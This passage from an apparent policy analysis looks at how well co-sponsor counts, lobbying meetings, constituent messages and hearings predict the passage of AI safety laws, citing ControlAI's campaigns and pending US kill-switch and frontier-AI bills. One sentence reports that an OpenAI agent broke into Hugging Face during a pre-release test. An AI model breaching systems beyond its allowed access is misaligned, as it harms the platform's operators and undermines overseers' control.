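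If they are right, the total number of co-sponsors leaves out much of the useful information. Colleagues learn little when a member co-sponsors a bill they expected that member to like. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so his support for a ban on superintelligence gives a moderate Republican almost no help in deciding whether to support it. An early signature from a Republican who usually opposes regulation would be more informative.

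In *Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (1997), Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young tested whether three features of a bill's co-sponsor list were associated with its progress at successive stages. A long list might suggest that a bill is popular, a list that spans the political spectrum might suggest that it is broadly acceptable, and a list that includes specialists might suggest that it is well designed. Co-sponsorship had little effect overall, and it mainly helped bills get a committee's attention, not pass.

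It makes sense that co-sponsors matter less as a bill advances. A committee chair with hundreds to choose from may look at the co-sponsors to decide which bills deserve time. By the time a bill reaches the floor, members know what party leaders want, how the committee voted and which groups object, so the list of co-sponsors adds little.

In *Issues and Institutions* (2005), Glen Krutz studied what he called *winnowing*, the process by which Congress picks the few bills that will get any committee attention and leaves the rest to die. Members can't read every bill, so they rely on cues, and the sponsor's position in Congress is an important one. Bills from majority-party members, and from members with influence on the relevant committee, were more likely to survive.

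Co-sponsors from the other party appear to be more informative than extra co-sponsors from the sponsor's own. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2023) uses several decades of data on Congress to compare the share of each legislator's co-sponsors who came from the opposing party with the legislator's effectiveness score. The score tracks how far a member's bills advance and gives more weight to important bills than to ceremonial ones. Legislators who attracted a larger share of their co-sponsors from the other party had higher scores, whether they were in the majority or the minority.

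That result is about legislators, so it can't be converted directly into a probability for one bill. A skilled legislator may write bills that appeal to both parties and also be good at getting them through committee. Adding a Republican co-sponsor to a Democrat's bill wouldn't give the Democrat those skills.

The older studies may also not reflect how Congress works now. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *2025 Annual Report* describes an article by Fang-Yi Chiou and Max Goplerud that found that the importance of ideology and majority-party membership to effective lawmaking has changed dramatically over time. Forecasters should therefore put less weight on exact effect sizes from the 1980s or 1990s than on the general pattern.

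### What the number adds once the sponsor is known

A long list of co-sponsors can seem to predict enactment only because well-placed sponsors recruit co-sponsors more easily. In an invented example of 10,000 bills, well-placed sponsors, who belong to the majority party and sit on the relevant committee, introduce 1,000, and 10% of those become law. Other members introduce the remaining 9,000, and 1% of those become law. Within each group, bills with at least 50 co-sponsors become law no more often than the rest.

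| Sponsor | 50 or more co-sponsors | Fewer than 50 co-sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 600 bills, 60 laws (10%) | 400 bills, 40 laws (10%) |
| Other | 900 bills, 9 laws (1%) | 8,100 bills, 81 laws (1%) |
| All | 1,500 bills, 69 laws (4.6%) | 8,500 bills, 121 laws (1.4%) |

In the bottom row, bills with many co-sponsors are more than three times as likely to become law. But once the sponsor's position is known, the number of co-sponsors doesn't help predict whether a bill will become law, because the chance is the same in both columns. A campaign that spent a year raising a bill's co-sponsor count from 20 to 60 would not have made it more likely to become law.

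Models of bill passage support focusing on sponsors and committees. In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (2012), Tae Yano, Noah Smith and John Wilkerson forecast whether House bills would get out of committee. Their basic model, which used features of the sponsor and the committee that received the bill, was already a strong predictor. Adding the words of the bill reduced the model's errors further.

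Nay tested how well a bill's text and facts about its context, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted enactment. Context predicted better than text alone when the model used bills as introduced, but text alone did better when it used their latest versions. Using both always worked best.

Together with Wilson and Young's findings, this suggests that the number of co-sponsors does little to improve a forecast that already accounts for the sponsor's party, the committee and the bill's content. Having co-sponsors from both parties probably helps more, as does having one on the committee that has to approve the bill. But even if support from both parties tripled the odds of enactment, a bill with a 1.7% chance would rise to only about 5%.

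The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act had all of these advantages. Senator Josh Hawley, a member of the Senate's Republican majority, introduced it in September 2025. Its co-sponsors included a Democrat and a Republican who sat on the Commerce Committee, which received the bill. Yet LegiSletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action on the bill as of June 2026.

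The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had a majority-party sponsor, Obernolte, and a co-sponsor from the other party, Lieu. Broadband Breakfast reports that by late November 2026, a year and a half after the bill's introduction, its committee had not held a *markup*, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. Most bills with favorable features also fail, so two stalled bills don't disprove the research, but they show why a campaign shouldn't present a Republican sponsor and a Democratic co-sponsor as evidence that a law is close.

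### Bills that become law inside other bills

The enactment rates above leave out bills that did not become law under their own numbers but whose provisions became law as part of another bill. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson looked for such bills, which they call "hitchhikers."

Counting "hitchhikers", bills that became law as part of other bills, made Congress look more productive. It also reduced the apparent advantage of majority-party and senior members, because members with less power over the agenda can get their proposals into someone else's bill. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

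A minority-party sponsor may have little chance of getting a floor vote, but a few pages of the bill can still be added to a defence or spending bill that has to pass, which weakens the case for using the sponsor's party to predict enactment. To get those pages added, the sponsor needs the support of the people negotiating the larger bill, who may care very little about how many co-sponsors the original had.

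The Center for Effective Lawmaking now counts text enacted inside other bills when it scores legislators. An evaluator can do the same for a campaign by listing the three or four provisions that matter most to the campaign and searching for them in the laws passed by the end of the Congress. The wording may have changed, so the evaluator has to compare what the provisions do as well as their wording. A law could share much of the original bill's text and still leave out the only clause that would have constrained an AI company.

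### The three bills before the current Congress

The superintelligence ban, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act were all still in committee in the autumn of 2026. The table lists the backers named in coverage or legislative records and may not match the final co-sponsor lists.

| Bill | Backers | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats; Casar and Yassamin Ansari, both Democrats | Senate Commerce; House Oversight |
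| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican | House Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and two other Republicans; Trahan and two other Democrats | House Energy and Commerce; House Science |

The ban is the weakest of the three on the features that predict enactment. Its named backers in Congress all come from one side of politics, and they introduced it when the other side controlled both chambers. Several employees of AI companies, who have no vote in Congress, also endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described its chances in the Republican-controlled Congress as slim.

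A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and require federal approval before deployment. Groups that worry about superintelligence disagree about the ban. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the issue seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The Standard notes that a Trump executive order rules out mandatory licensing before models are released, so the president would probably veto the bill.

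The AI Kill Switch Act would require less and has support from both parties. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, also backed a kill switch requirement in October. His support is useful, but the bill went to a different committee. Hindustan Times reports that Trump has also said he favours kill switches, which may make a veto less likely.

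Lieu wants the bill to pass in the *lame duck* session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. In late November it was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill might not cover a breach like the one that preceded it, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers incidents that occur outside such tests and involve systems companies offer to others.

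A single objection blocked an attempt to speed up a separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but leave the companies in charge of using it. On 16 September, its sponsor, Republican Senator John Kennedy, asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, even when a majority supports the bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the mandate was too open-ended. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported it.

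The FRONTIER Act started with the best set of backers. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed Obernolte as sponsor and five co-sponsors, with three of the six from each party. Six is a small number for a House bill, but the even party split is more informative than the total. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join a combined package that would get a floor vote in December.

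That balance may not last. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a different version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The other co-sponsors signed on to the original bill and may not support the new version.

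### What changes in January 2027

If the three bills lapse on 3 January and their sponsors reintroduce them, each will get a new number and have no co-sponsors until members sign again. A campaign that adds co-sponsors from the old Congress to those in the new one may count some members twice and include others who have lost their seats. The share of former co-sponsors who sign the new version is more useful than this combined total, particularly if the text has changed.

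Democratic control will help the Democratic sponsors, because Trahan, Lieu and Casar will be in the House majority and Sanders will sit with the majority in the Senate. House Democrats have also elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, so he will help set its agenda. But committee chairs will still decide which bills get a hearing, and they may prefer their own.

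Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it could take over part of their work. The dispute matters for bills like the Great American AI Act, which could have gone to eight committees. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which may compete with Trahan's bill for time and co-sponsors.

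Democrats will still need Republican co-sponsors. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, ending debate in the Senate will take 4 Republican votes, and overriding a veto would take 11 in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Another 50 Democratic co-sponsors would show that the bill is popular within the majority party, but wouldn't bring it closer to getting those Republican votes.

The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is one place to look for Republican support. It has more than two dozen members, and one of its three co-chairs is Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act. Joining the caucus doesn't commit members to any bill, so a better sign of support would be several of its Republican members co-sponsoring the same bill early in 2027, especially if they sit on the committee that has to approve it.

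## Meetings with lawmakers and messages from constituents

The number of meetings a campaign holds with lawmakers, or of messages constituents send them, mostly measures the campaign's own activity. A lawmaker can meet with a campaign and still disagree with it, and constituents can send messages whether or not the lawmaker is receptive. Contact makes a law more likely only if it changes what enough lawmakers do to pass a bill.

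Researchers have tested whether contact with lawmakers works by running *field experiments* inside real campaigns. A random draw decides which legislators hear from the campaign, so a later difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the contact. Simply comparing the lawmakers a campaign met with those it didn't can't show this, because campaigns choose whom to approach and lawmakers choose whom to see. Only a handful of these experiments exist. Most took place in American state legislatures, and none of those described below concerned AI.

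### Who gets a meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, requested meetings with members of the House of Representatives to persuade them to co-sponsor a bill to ban a chemical. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) used these requests to test whether political donors get better access. The sample was 191 representatives from one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill.

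In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. CREDO emailed the representative's scheduler and sent one reminder if nobody replied. The emails were identical except that those sent to a randomly chosen third of the offices described the visitors as donors, while the rest described them as constituents.

| Most senior person the office offered | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
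|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but it more than tripled the chance of meeting someone senior. The differences in access to senior staff are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in access to representatives themselves could be (p = 0.07).

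The percentages imply about 86 meetings, and representatives attended only 8 of them. CREDO could have truthfully reported either number, so readers need to know whether a campaign is counting all meetings with offices or only those that elected members attended.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the meetings won support. Nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. The House never voted on the bill.

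### Briefings from staff and from lobbyists

The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings lead legislators who agree to listen to co-sponsor more bills. In 2015 a staff member of the veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature briefed 76 legislators one-to-one. Each heard about 4 of 16 bills to help veterans, and Zelizer chose the four at random. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about and 8.1% of the others. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports this as a 60% increase over the usual rate. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one of them to co-sponsor a bill.

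One of the bills contained a drafting error, which the briefing criticized. Legislators who had heard about the error were less likely to co-sponsor that bill or vote for it, so a thorough briefing can reduce support for a bill.

The next year Zelizer and two colleagues went back to the same legislature with a second messenger. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes him as a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned on veterans' issues and knew many of the members. The researchers assigned 24 legislators to him and 29 to the caucus staff member, and used 28 more as a comparison group. Both messengers gave the same information in person.

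Legislators co-sponsored 16.3% of the bills they weren't briefed on, 13.5% of those the advocate briefed them on, and 26.7% of those the staff member briefed them on. But the staff member happened to cover the two most popular bills more often. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the staff member's briefings raised co-sponsorship by 4 percentage points and the advocate's lowered it by about 1.

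Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a non-partisan staff member more than an outside advocate. That is plausible, and the 2015 result supports it, but the 2016 figures alone are weak evidence. The staff member's estimated effect was 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The finding about the advocate is firmer, because his results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the 5 points found in 2015.

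The other three experiments took place in a northern state with full-time, well-paid legislators. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet support for two items in the state budget, and also sent a randomly chosen group of them a one-page research summary. Those who received the summary were slightly less likely to tweet, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges wrote to roughly half of 196 legislators about student aid, and nobody in either half tweeted.

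These three experiments could have missed some of lobbying's influence. Very few legislators tweeted, regardless of what they received, and a legislator might support a budget item without posting about it. The experiments also excluded some of the most powerful legislators. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders himself, so the researchers could not randomize whether those leaders were contacted, and the 2018 study also excluded leaders of important committees. Lobbyists may have most of their influence over these leaders, or earlier, while the bill is still being drafted.

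Camp and colleagues also discuss two experiments by others. In one, a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying legislative staff changed the legislators' public positions only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol building.

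### Emails and calls before a vote

The largest effects come from constituents. In New Hampshire, a coalition got citizens to email state legislators in support of a smoke-free workplace bill. *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023) reports that the emails raised support in critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on such campaigns, each targeted legislator received only about three emails. New Hampshire legislators represent roughly 3,000 people each, so three emails may be a lot for them.

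Bergan and Rick Cole ran a similar test in Michigan in 2011, reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), on a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned legislators to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents and read them a description of the bill. It connected those who agreed to help directly to their legislator's office, and its script suggested that they give their names and urge support for the bill.

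*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) estimates that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. This may be because state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls are enough to get their attention, but the study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra calls.

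The table sets these results beside those for briefings and lobbying.

| Who made contact | Subject | What researchers measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staff member, 2015 | Veterans' bills | Co-sponsorship | Up about 5 points |
| Caucus staff member, 2016 | Veterans' bills | Co-sponsorship | Up 4 points, possibly chance |
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | Veterans' bills | Co-sponsorship | None detected |
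| College lobbyist, 2016 and 2017 | Two budget items | Tweets | None detected |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Student aid | Tweets | None detected |
| Constituents by email, New Hampshire | Smoke-free workplaces | Votes | Up about 20 points |
| Constituents by phone, Michigan | Anti-bullying policies | Final vote | Up 11 to 12 points |

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed most obviously in who delivered the message. Constituents can vote a legislator out, the caucus staff member worked for the legislature, and a lobbyist represents a client. The requests also differed. The New Hampshire and Michigan constituents asked legislators to vote for one bill that was about to come up, which took no extra work. Requests to co-sponsor a bill or write a tweet asked for something most legislators would not otherwise have done.

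Chance may also account for some of the gap. The two studies of constituents each tested a single bill, so neither can show how much the effect varies between bills. The effect on a typical bill could be much smaller than 12 or 20 points.

Most of the bills in these experiments were also easier to support than a law on advanced AI. Nine of the 16 veterans' bills in the 2016 study became law, far above any plausible base rate for AI bills. The Michigan bill had opponents, including a conservative Christian group and some Republicans who thought it would promote gay rights, but it attracted little media coverage. Bergan expects smaller effects on more prominent and more polarising subjects.

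Briefings are probably less likely to change lawmakers' minds about AI now than in early 2025. At that time, many British lawmakers had never heard of extinction risk from AI, their parties had no settled view of it, and few constituents wrote to them about it. By December 2026, the British prime minister had a position, Congress had several competing bills, and American voters were telling pollsters that AI mattered to their vote. A lawmaker who attends a first briefing now has probably heard from other groups already, so results from 2025 may overstate what future meetings will achieve.

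Legislators are also less open to people who disagree with them. Bergan describes survey experiments in which state and local policymakers rated an imaginary constituent as less knowledgeable if the constituent disagreed with them. In a later survey about the minimum wage, local officials rated letter writers who disagreed with them lower on all five qualities measured, including sincerity. Citing a study in the letter made officials more likely to think the writer understood the subject, but the survey didn't test whether it made them more likely to change their vote.

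Contact may achieve more than these estimates imply. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues that legislators take cues from each other, so persuading one can bring in colleagues whom the campaign never met. If so, some legislators in the comparison group will also have changed position, and the experiments will understate the effect of a briefing. Zelizer's argument supports ControlAI's claim that each supporter makes the next one easier to win.

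### From changed votes to changed laws

Persuading some legislators is often not enough to change a bill's outcome. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) note that many studies examine how lobbying affects individual legislators, but few connect it to bills' final outcomes. Zelizer tried to do so with experiments in which a bipartisan caucus discussed some bills and not others. One summary of the experiments is titled *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*.

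In Britain, for example, suppose constituents phoned all 411 Labour MPs elected in 2024 about a bill that the government opposed, and the calls had the same effect as in Michigan. About 49 of the MPs would change sides. Defeating the government would take about 90, so the bill would still fail. Even 49 is an optimistic estimate, because party whips would be pressing the same MPs to vote with the government.

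If Zelizer's estimate that one briefing in 20 produces a co-sponsor applies to Congress, briefing 90 offices would add four or five co-sponsors to a bill. They would barely change the bill's chances unless they came from the other party or the committee handling the bill.

*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. It combines the New Hampshire and Michigan results, adjusted downward as a precaution, with how often past votes were close enough to flip. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million.

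Those figures are useful mainly as a guide to scale. In the model, every message adds the same small amount to the chance of success, yet in Michigan the extra calls made no detectable difference. No experiment has tested the model's method of scaling up from a state to Congress, which adjusts for population and the attention Congress gets.

Larger studies of lobbying give campaigns with little money some reason for hope. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and compared each side's resources with the outcome. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, neither campaign donations nor lobbying spending predicted which side won. Baumgartner and his colleagues still doubted that money was useless. They suggested that spending by opposing sides may cancel out, or that rich and poor groups often work in the same alliance,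 which would conceal any advantage the rich ones have.

The study was observational, so it can't show whether spending helps, but forecasters can still use it. If total spending did not predict the winner across 98 issues, one side's count of meetings is unlikely to do so on its own.

### ControlAI's briefings

In March 2026, ControlAI reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. The lawmakers sit in several countries, so no single bill could come before all of them. In most of the congressional offices, ControlAI met staff rather than the member. lgonza reports that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months.

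Ninety offices are 17% of Congress and 18 members are 3%, and the two figures describe quite different levels of access. Meeting staff is still useful, since aides advise members on bills and often write the first draft of them. Meeting an aide who handles technology for a member of the Commerce Committee may matter more than meeting a member with no interest in the subject.

ControlAI's meetings with 18 members are a good result by the standard of the CREDO experiment. Representatives attended about one in eleven of CREDO's meetings, while ControlAI met roughly one member for every five offices where it briefed staff. The comparison is loose because CREDO stopped after two emails and sought meetings on particular dates, while ControlAI had nine months to keep asking.

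Repeat meetings make it harder to compare campaigns. A count of meetings includes them, but a count of lawmakers briefed doesn't. A group that meets the same ten sympathetic offices every month will report 120 meetings a year, and so will a group that meets 120 offices once each. The second group has reached more people, but the first may have done more to get a bill written. *Writing Your Representatives* notes a common view among lobbyists that their value comes from long relationships, which experiments with one or two contacts can't test.

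An evaluator could learn much more from a list that records, for each office, who attended and how often, what the campaign asked for, and what the office did in the following six months. A campaign can publish the totals and keep the names private. ControlAI's conversion rate in the UK provides some of this information because it links briefings to signatures.

### ControlAI's messages

Andrea reports that more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers by January 2026, or about five messages each. The number of people is a better measure of public support than the number of messages, because one person can send the same opinion to several lawmakers. An American who writes to their representative and both senators, for example, sends three messages.

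For Congress, 160,000 messages would not be a large number. Even if all of them had gone there, each member would have received about 300 in fourteen months, or five a week. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member in 2013 and suggests that the number may have doubled since. The post's model gives 160,000 messages about a single vote in Congress a chance of about 7% of changing the result, but ControlAI's messages went to two countries and most did not concern a single vote.

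The wording of the messages also matters. ControlAI's website lets people write their own message or send a standard letter, which *Writing Your Representatives* describes as raising general concern about the risk from AI without naming a bill. In New Hampshire and Michigan, constituents asked for a yes vote on a specific bill. A legislator can reply to a general letter by saying they share the concern, without taking any action.

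Legislators could once treat a large volume of mail as a sign that voters cared, because writing took effort. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues that technology has undermined this, since ten thousand emails now cost about as much to produce as a hundred. Offices have received so many copies of the same letter that staff have had to find new ways to handle them. In a survey cited by *Writing Your Representatives*, senior congressional staff gave the most weight to in-person visits, followed by individual messages, lobbyists, and form letters. Most said that even form letters had some influence, although staff have a reason to say they listen to voters.

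Message counts rarely separate form letters from personal ones. ControlAI could report how many people changed the standard text and how many wrote more than once.

lgonza writes that British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, and estimates that these won 5 to 10 of the campaign's 125 signatories. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each signature, compared with two briefings for each new supporter among the lawmakers who agreed to meet. The emails take the campaign very little effort, so they could still be a good use of its time. They may also have persuaded some MPs to accept a meeting, and any support that followed would be credited to the briefing.

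The estimate of 5 to 10 has no comparison group, so it may include MPs who would have signed anyway. ControlAI could test this at almost no cost, since about a quarter of its mailing list of more than 200,000 is British. It could randomly choose half the constituencies, ask subscribers there to write first, and compare how many MPs in each half sign over the next two months.

### Whom the AI industry meets

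Companies that an AI law would regulate also meet with lawmakers. In the British government's published records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others who favour AI development, compared with about one for ControlAI.

| | AI industry and allies | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meetings about AI, all departments | At least 530 | About 1 |
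| Of these, at the technology department | 314 | 0 |
| Organisations with access to ministers | More than 50 | 1 |
| People they mainly meet | Ministers and senior officials | Backbench MPs and peers |

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, more than the 28 that lgonza counts for everyone outside the industry combined. lgonza also gives a ratio of 8.7 industry voices to one from outside. These figures don't quite match, because 314 industry meetings at that ratio would imply about 36 for everyone else, but companies had far more access on either figure.

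lgonza warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two sides concentrate on different people. MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can count how many backbenchers the companies met. The 530 is also a minimum, because the records leave out special advisers and informal contact. And as lgonza says, meeting businesses is part of a minister's job.

The units also differ, because the 530 counts every meeting, including repeat visits, by more than 50 organisations, or roughly ten each. Many of those organisations probably wanted to discuss investment, data centres or government contracts rather than regulation. ControlAI is one small group with one subject, so a fairer comparison would include all the groups that want binding rules and, from the 530, only the meetings about regulation. The published records may not describe the meetings in enough detail to do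 that.

Even so, the imbalance is relevant to the chance of a law, because the 314 meetings were at the department that would write an AI bill, which is closer to the decision than backbenchers are. But the industry's meeting count should be read with the same caution as ControlAI's, since it shows that companies had many chances to persuade ministers, not how often they succeeded.

### The Center for AI Policy

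The Center for AI Policy reported its meetings with congressional offices as part of its progress, but Congress never passed the law it wanted. In its last public appeal, the group said it had done its job well and needed money to continue. It ran out of funding and closed in 2025.

The closure is better evidence about the group's donors than about its meetings. Donors may have doubted its strategy, preferred another group, or had less to give that year. The closure doesn't prove that the meetings failed, just as the meetings didn't prove that a law was near.

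Some of the meetings may have had an effect after the group had gone. An aide who first heard about frontier AI from the Center could have helped draft one of the 2026 bills. But congressional aides change jobs often, and they may have taken what they learned with them when they left the office. An evaluator could ask the aides who worked on those bills where their ideas came from.

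## Invitations to testify and media mentions

Invitations to testify and media mentions bring a campaign attention, though the committee or newspaper may not agree with it. Attention matters because legislatures rarely regulate an industry over a problem that nobody is discussing, but a lot more has to happen before a law is enacted.

### From attention to law

Political scientists often divide the process into stages. A simple version has four:

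- *Public agenda*: many people are talking about the subject.
- *Legislative agenda*: lawmakers give it time, in a hearing, a debate or a bill.
- *Decision*: the legislature passes a law or doesn't.
- *Content*: the law contains what the campaign wanted, or something weaker.

Different people control each stage. Editors and readers have the most influence over the public agenda, while committee chairs and party leaders decide what the legislature spends time on. A decision needs a majority, and its content often depends on a few negotiators.

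In the following invented example, 200 of 1,000 subjects get heavy news coverage.

| | Heavy coverage | Little coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 200 | 800 |
| Subjects that get a hearing | 80 | 40 |
| Subjects that lead to a law | 8 | 4 |
| Laws with the content the campaign wanted | 2 | 1 |

Coverage predicts hearings well here, because 40% of the heavily covered subjects get one, compared with only 5% of the others. Among subjects that have had a hearing, coverage doesn't help predict whether a law will follow or what it will contain. In both columns, 10% of the subjects with hearings lead to a law, and 25% of those laws have the content the campaign wanted.

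Someone who knows only that a subject has heavy coverage should raise their estimate of its chance of becoming law from 1.2% to 4%. But 198 of the 200 heavily covered subjects don't produce the law the campaign asked for.

Attention can also change the later stages. It may push a government to act, or alert opponents who would have ignored an obscure bill.

### Who chooses the witnesses

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) compiles records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and the 755,540 witnesses who appeared at them. Committee members and their staff suggest witnesses, but the chair makes the final decision. Since 1970, the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing.

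Committee chairs sometimes want a range of opinions and sometimes want witnesses who will support one side. An evaluator should therefore find out who invited the witness. An invitation from the chair is a better sign for a campaign than one from the minority, because the chair decides whether a bill gets a vote.

The mix of witnesses at House hearings also depended on whether the committee was considering a bill. Committees drew a larger share of witnesses from think tanks, universities, government agencies and corporations when there was no bill, and a larger share from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups when there was one. Ban and colleagues argue that committees first want expertise on a problem and later want to know how the affected groups will react to a particular solution.

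Invitations to AI researchers may therefore come mostly while a committee is still exploring the subject. A campaign group like ControlAI would probably count as a nonprofit, and the study found no clear difference between the two kinds of hearing for nonprofits. For any witness, a hearing on a specific bill is closer to enacted law than a general inquiry is.

Invitations can also increase for reasons unrelated to a campaign's work. When the president's party did not control the House, government officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about 2 points, from an average of 9.3%. Ban and colleagues suggest that committees are wary of officials who answer to a president from the other party, so they look for expertise elsewhere.

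The US will enter such a period in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House under a Republican president. AI researchers may receive more invitations that year even if no lawmaker has become more worried about AI. A campaign that reports a rise should compare it with the change in invitations to similar experts on other subjects.

### How often hearings lead to laws

Ban and colleagues don't estimate how often a hearing leads to a law. That rate would be hard to define because a dozen hearings may precede one law, and committees also hold hearings to oversee agencies, investigate events and question nominees.

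Congress held about 1,250 hearings a year in the period covered by the hearing data, and it enacted about 180 laws a year between 2001 and 2015. If both rates applied in the same year, at most about one hearing in seven could have led to a separate law. This limit is rough because hearings have become less frequent, which would raise it somewhat, and Congress passes many minor laws without a hearing, which would lower it.

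Some testimony affects legislation. Ban and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which information from hearings changed the content of bills or their outcome. These cases are a good reason for a campaign to accept an invitation, but a forecaster can't learn from them how often testimony has that effect.

### The Senate hearings and forums of 2023

The US Senate gave AI an unusual amount of attention in 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. In July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums", including one on "doomsday scenarios", with executives, academics and campaigners.

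The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development, and left any legislation for committees to write.

Congress has not created the licensing agency, and the main bills to regulate frontier AI were still proposals in early December 2026, three and a half years after Altman testified. The only enacted law on Steptoe's list concerns intimate images, a different problem from the one Altman testified about.

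The hearings may have had slower effects. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, later worked together on AI bills, including Hawley's stalled Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, it may be reasonable to trace part of it to the 2023 hearings. But Congress did not regulate frontier AI within three years of Altman's hearing, so the hearing was a poor predictor over that period.

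### The Canadian hearings

Andrea credits ControlAI with bringing about several hearings in the Canadian Parliament on superintelligence and the risks of AI. The hearings were all part of one study by the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. The motion for the study, quoted in the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), was to assess AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated".

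The next table shows some of the meetings, with witnesses as listed in the official record and in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

| Date | Witnesses included |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI |
| 26 January 2026 | Andrea Miotti of ControlAI; AI Governance and Safety Canada; the Human Line Project |
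| 2 February 2026 | Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk; Canada's privacy commissioner |
| 5 February 2026 | Evan Solomon, the minister for AI |

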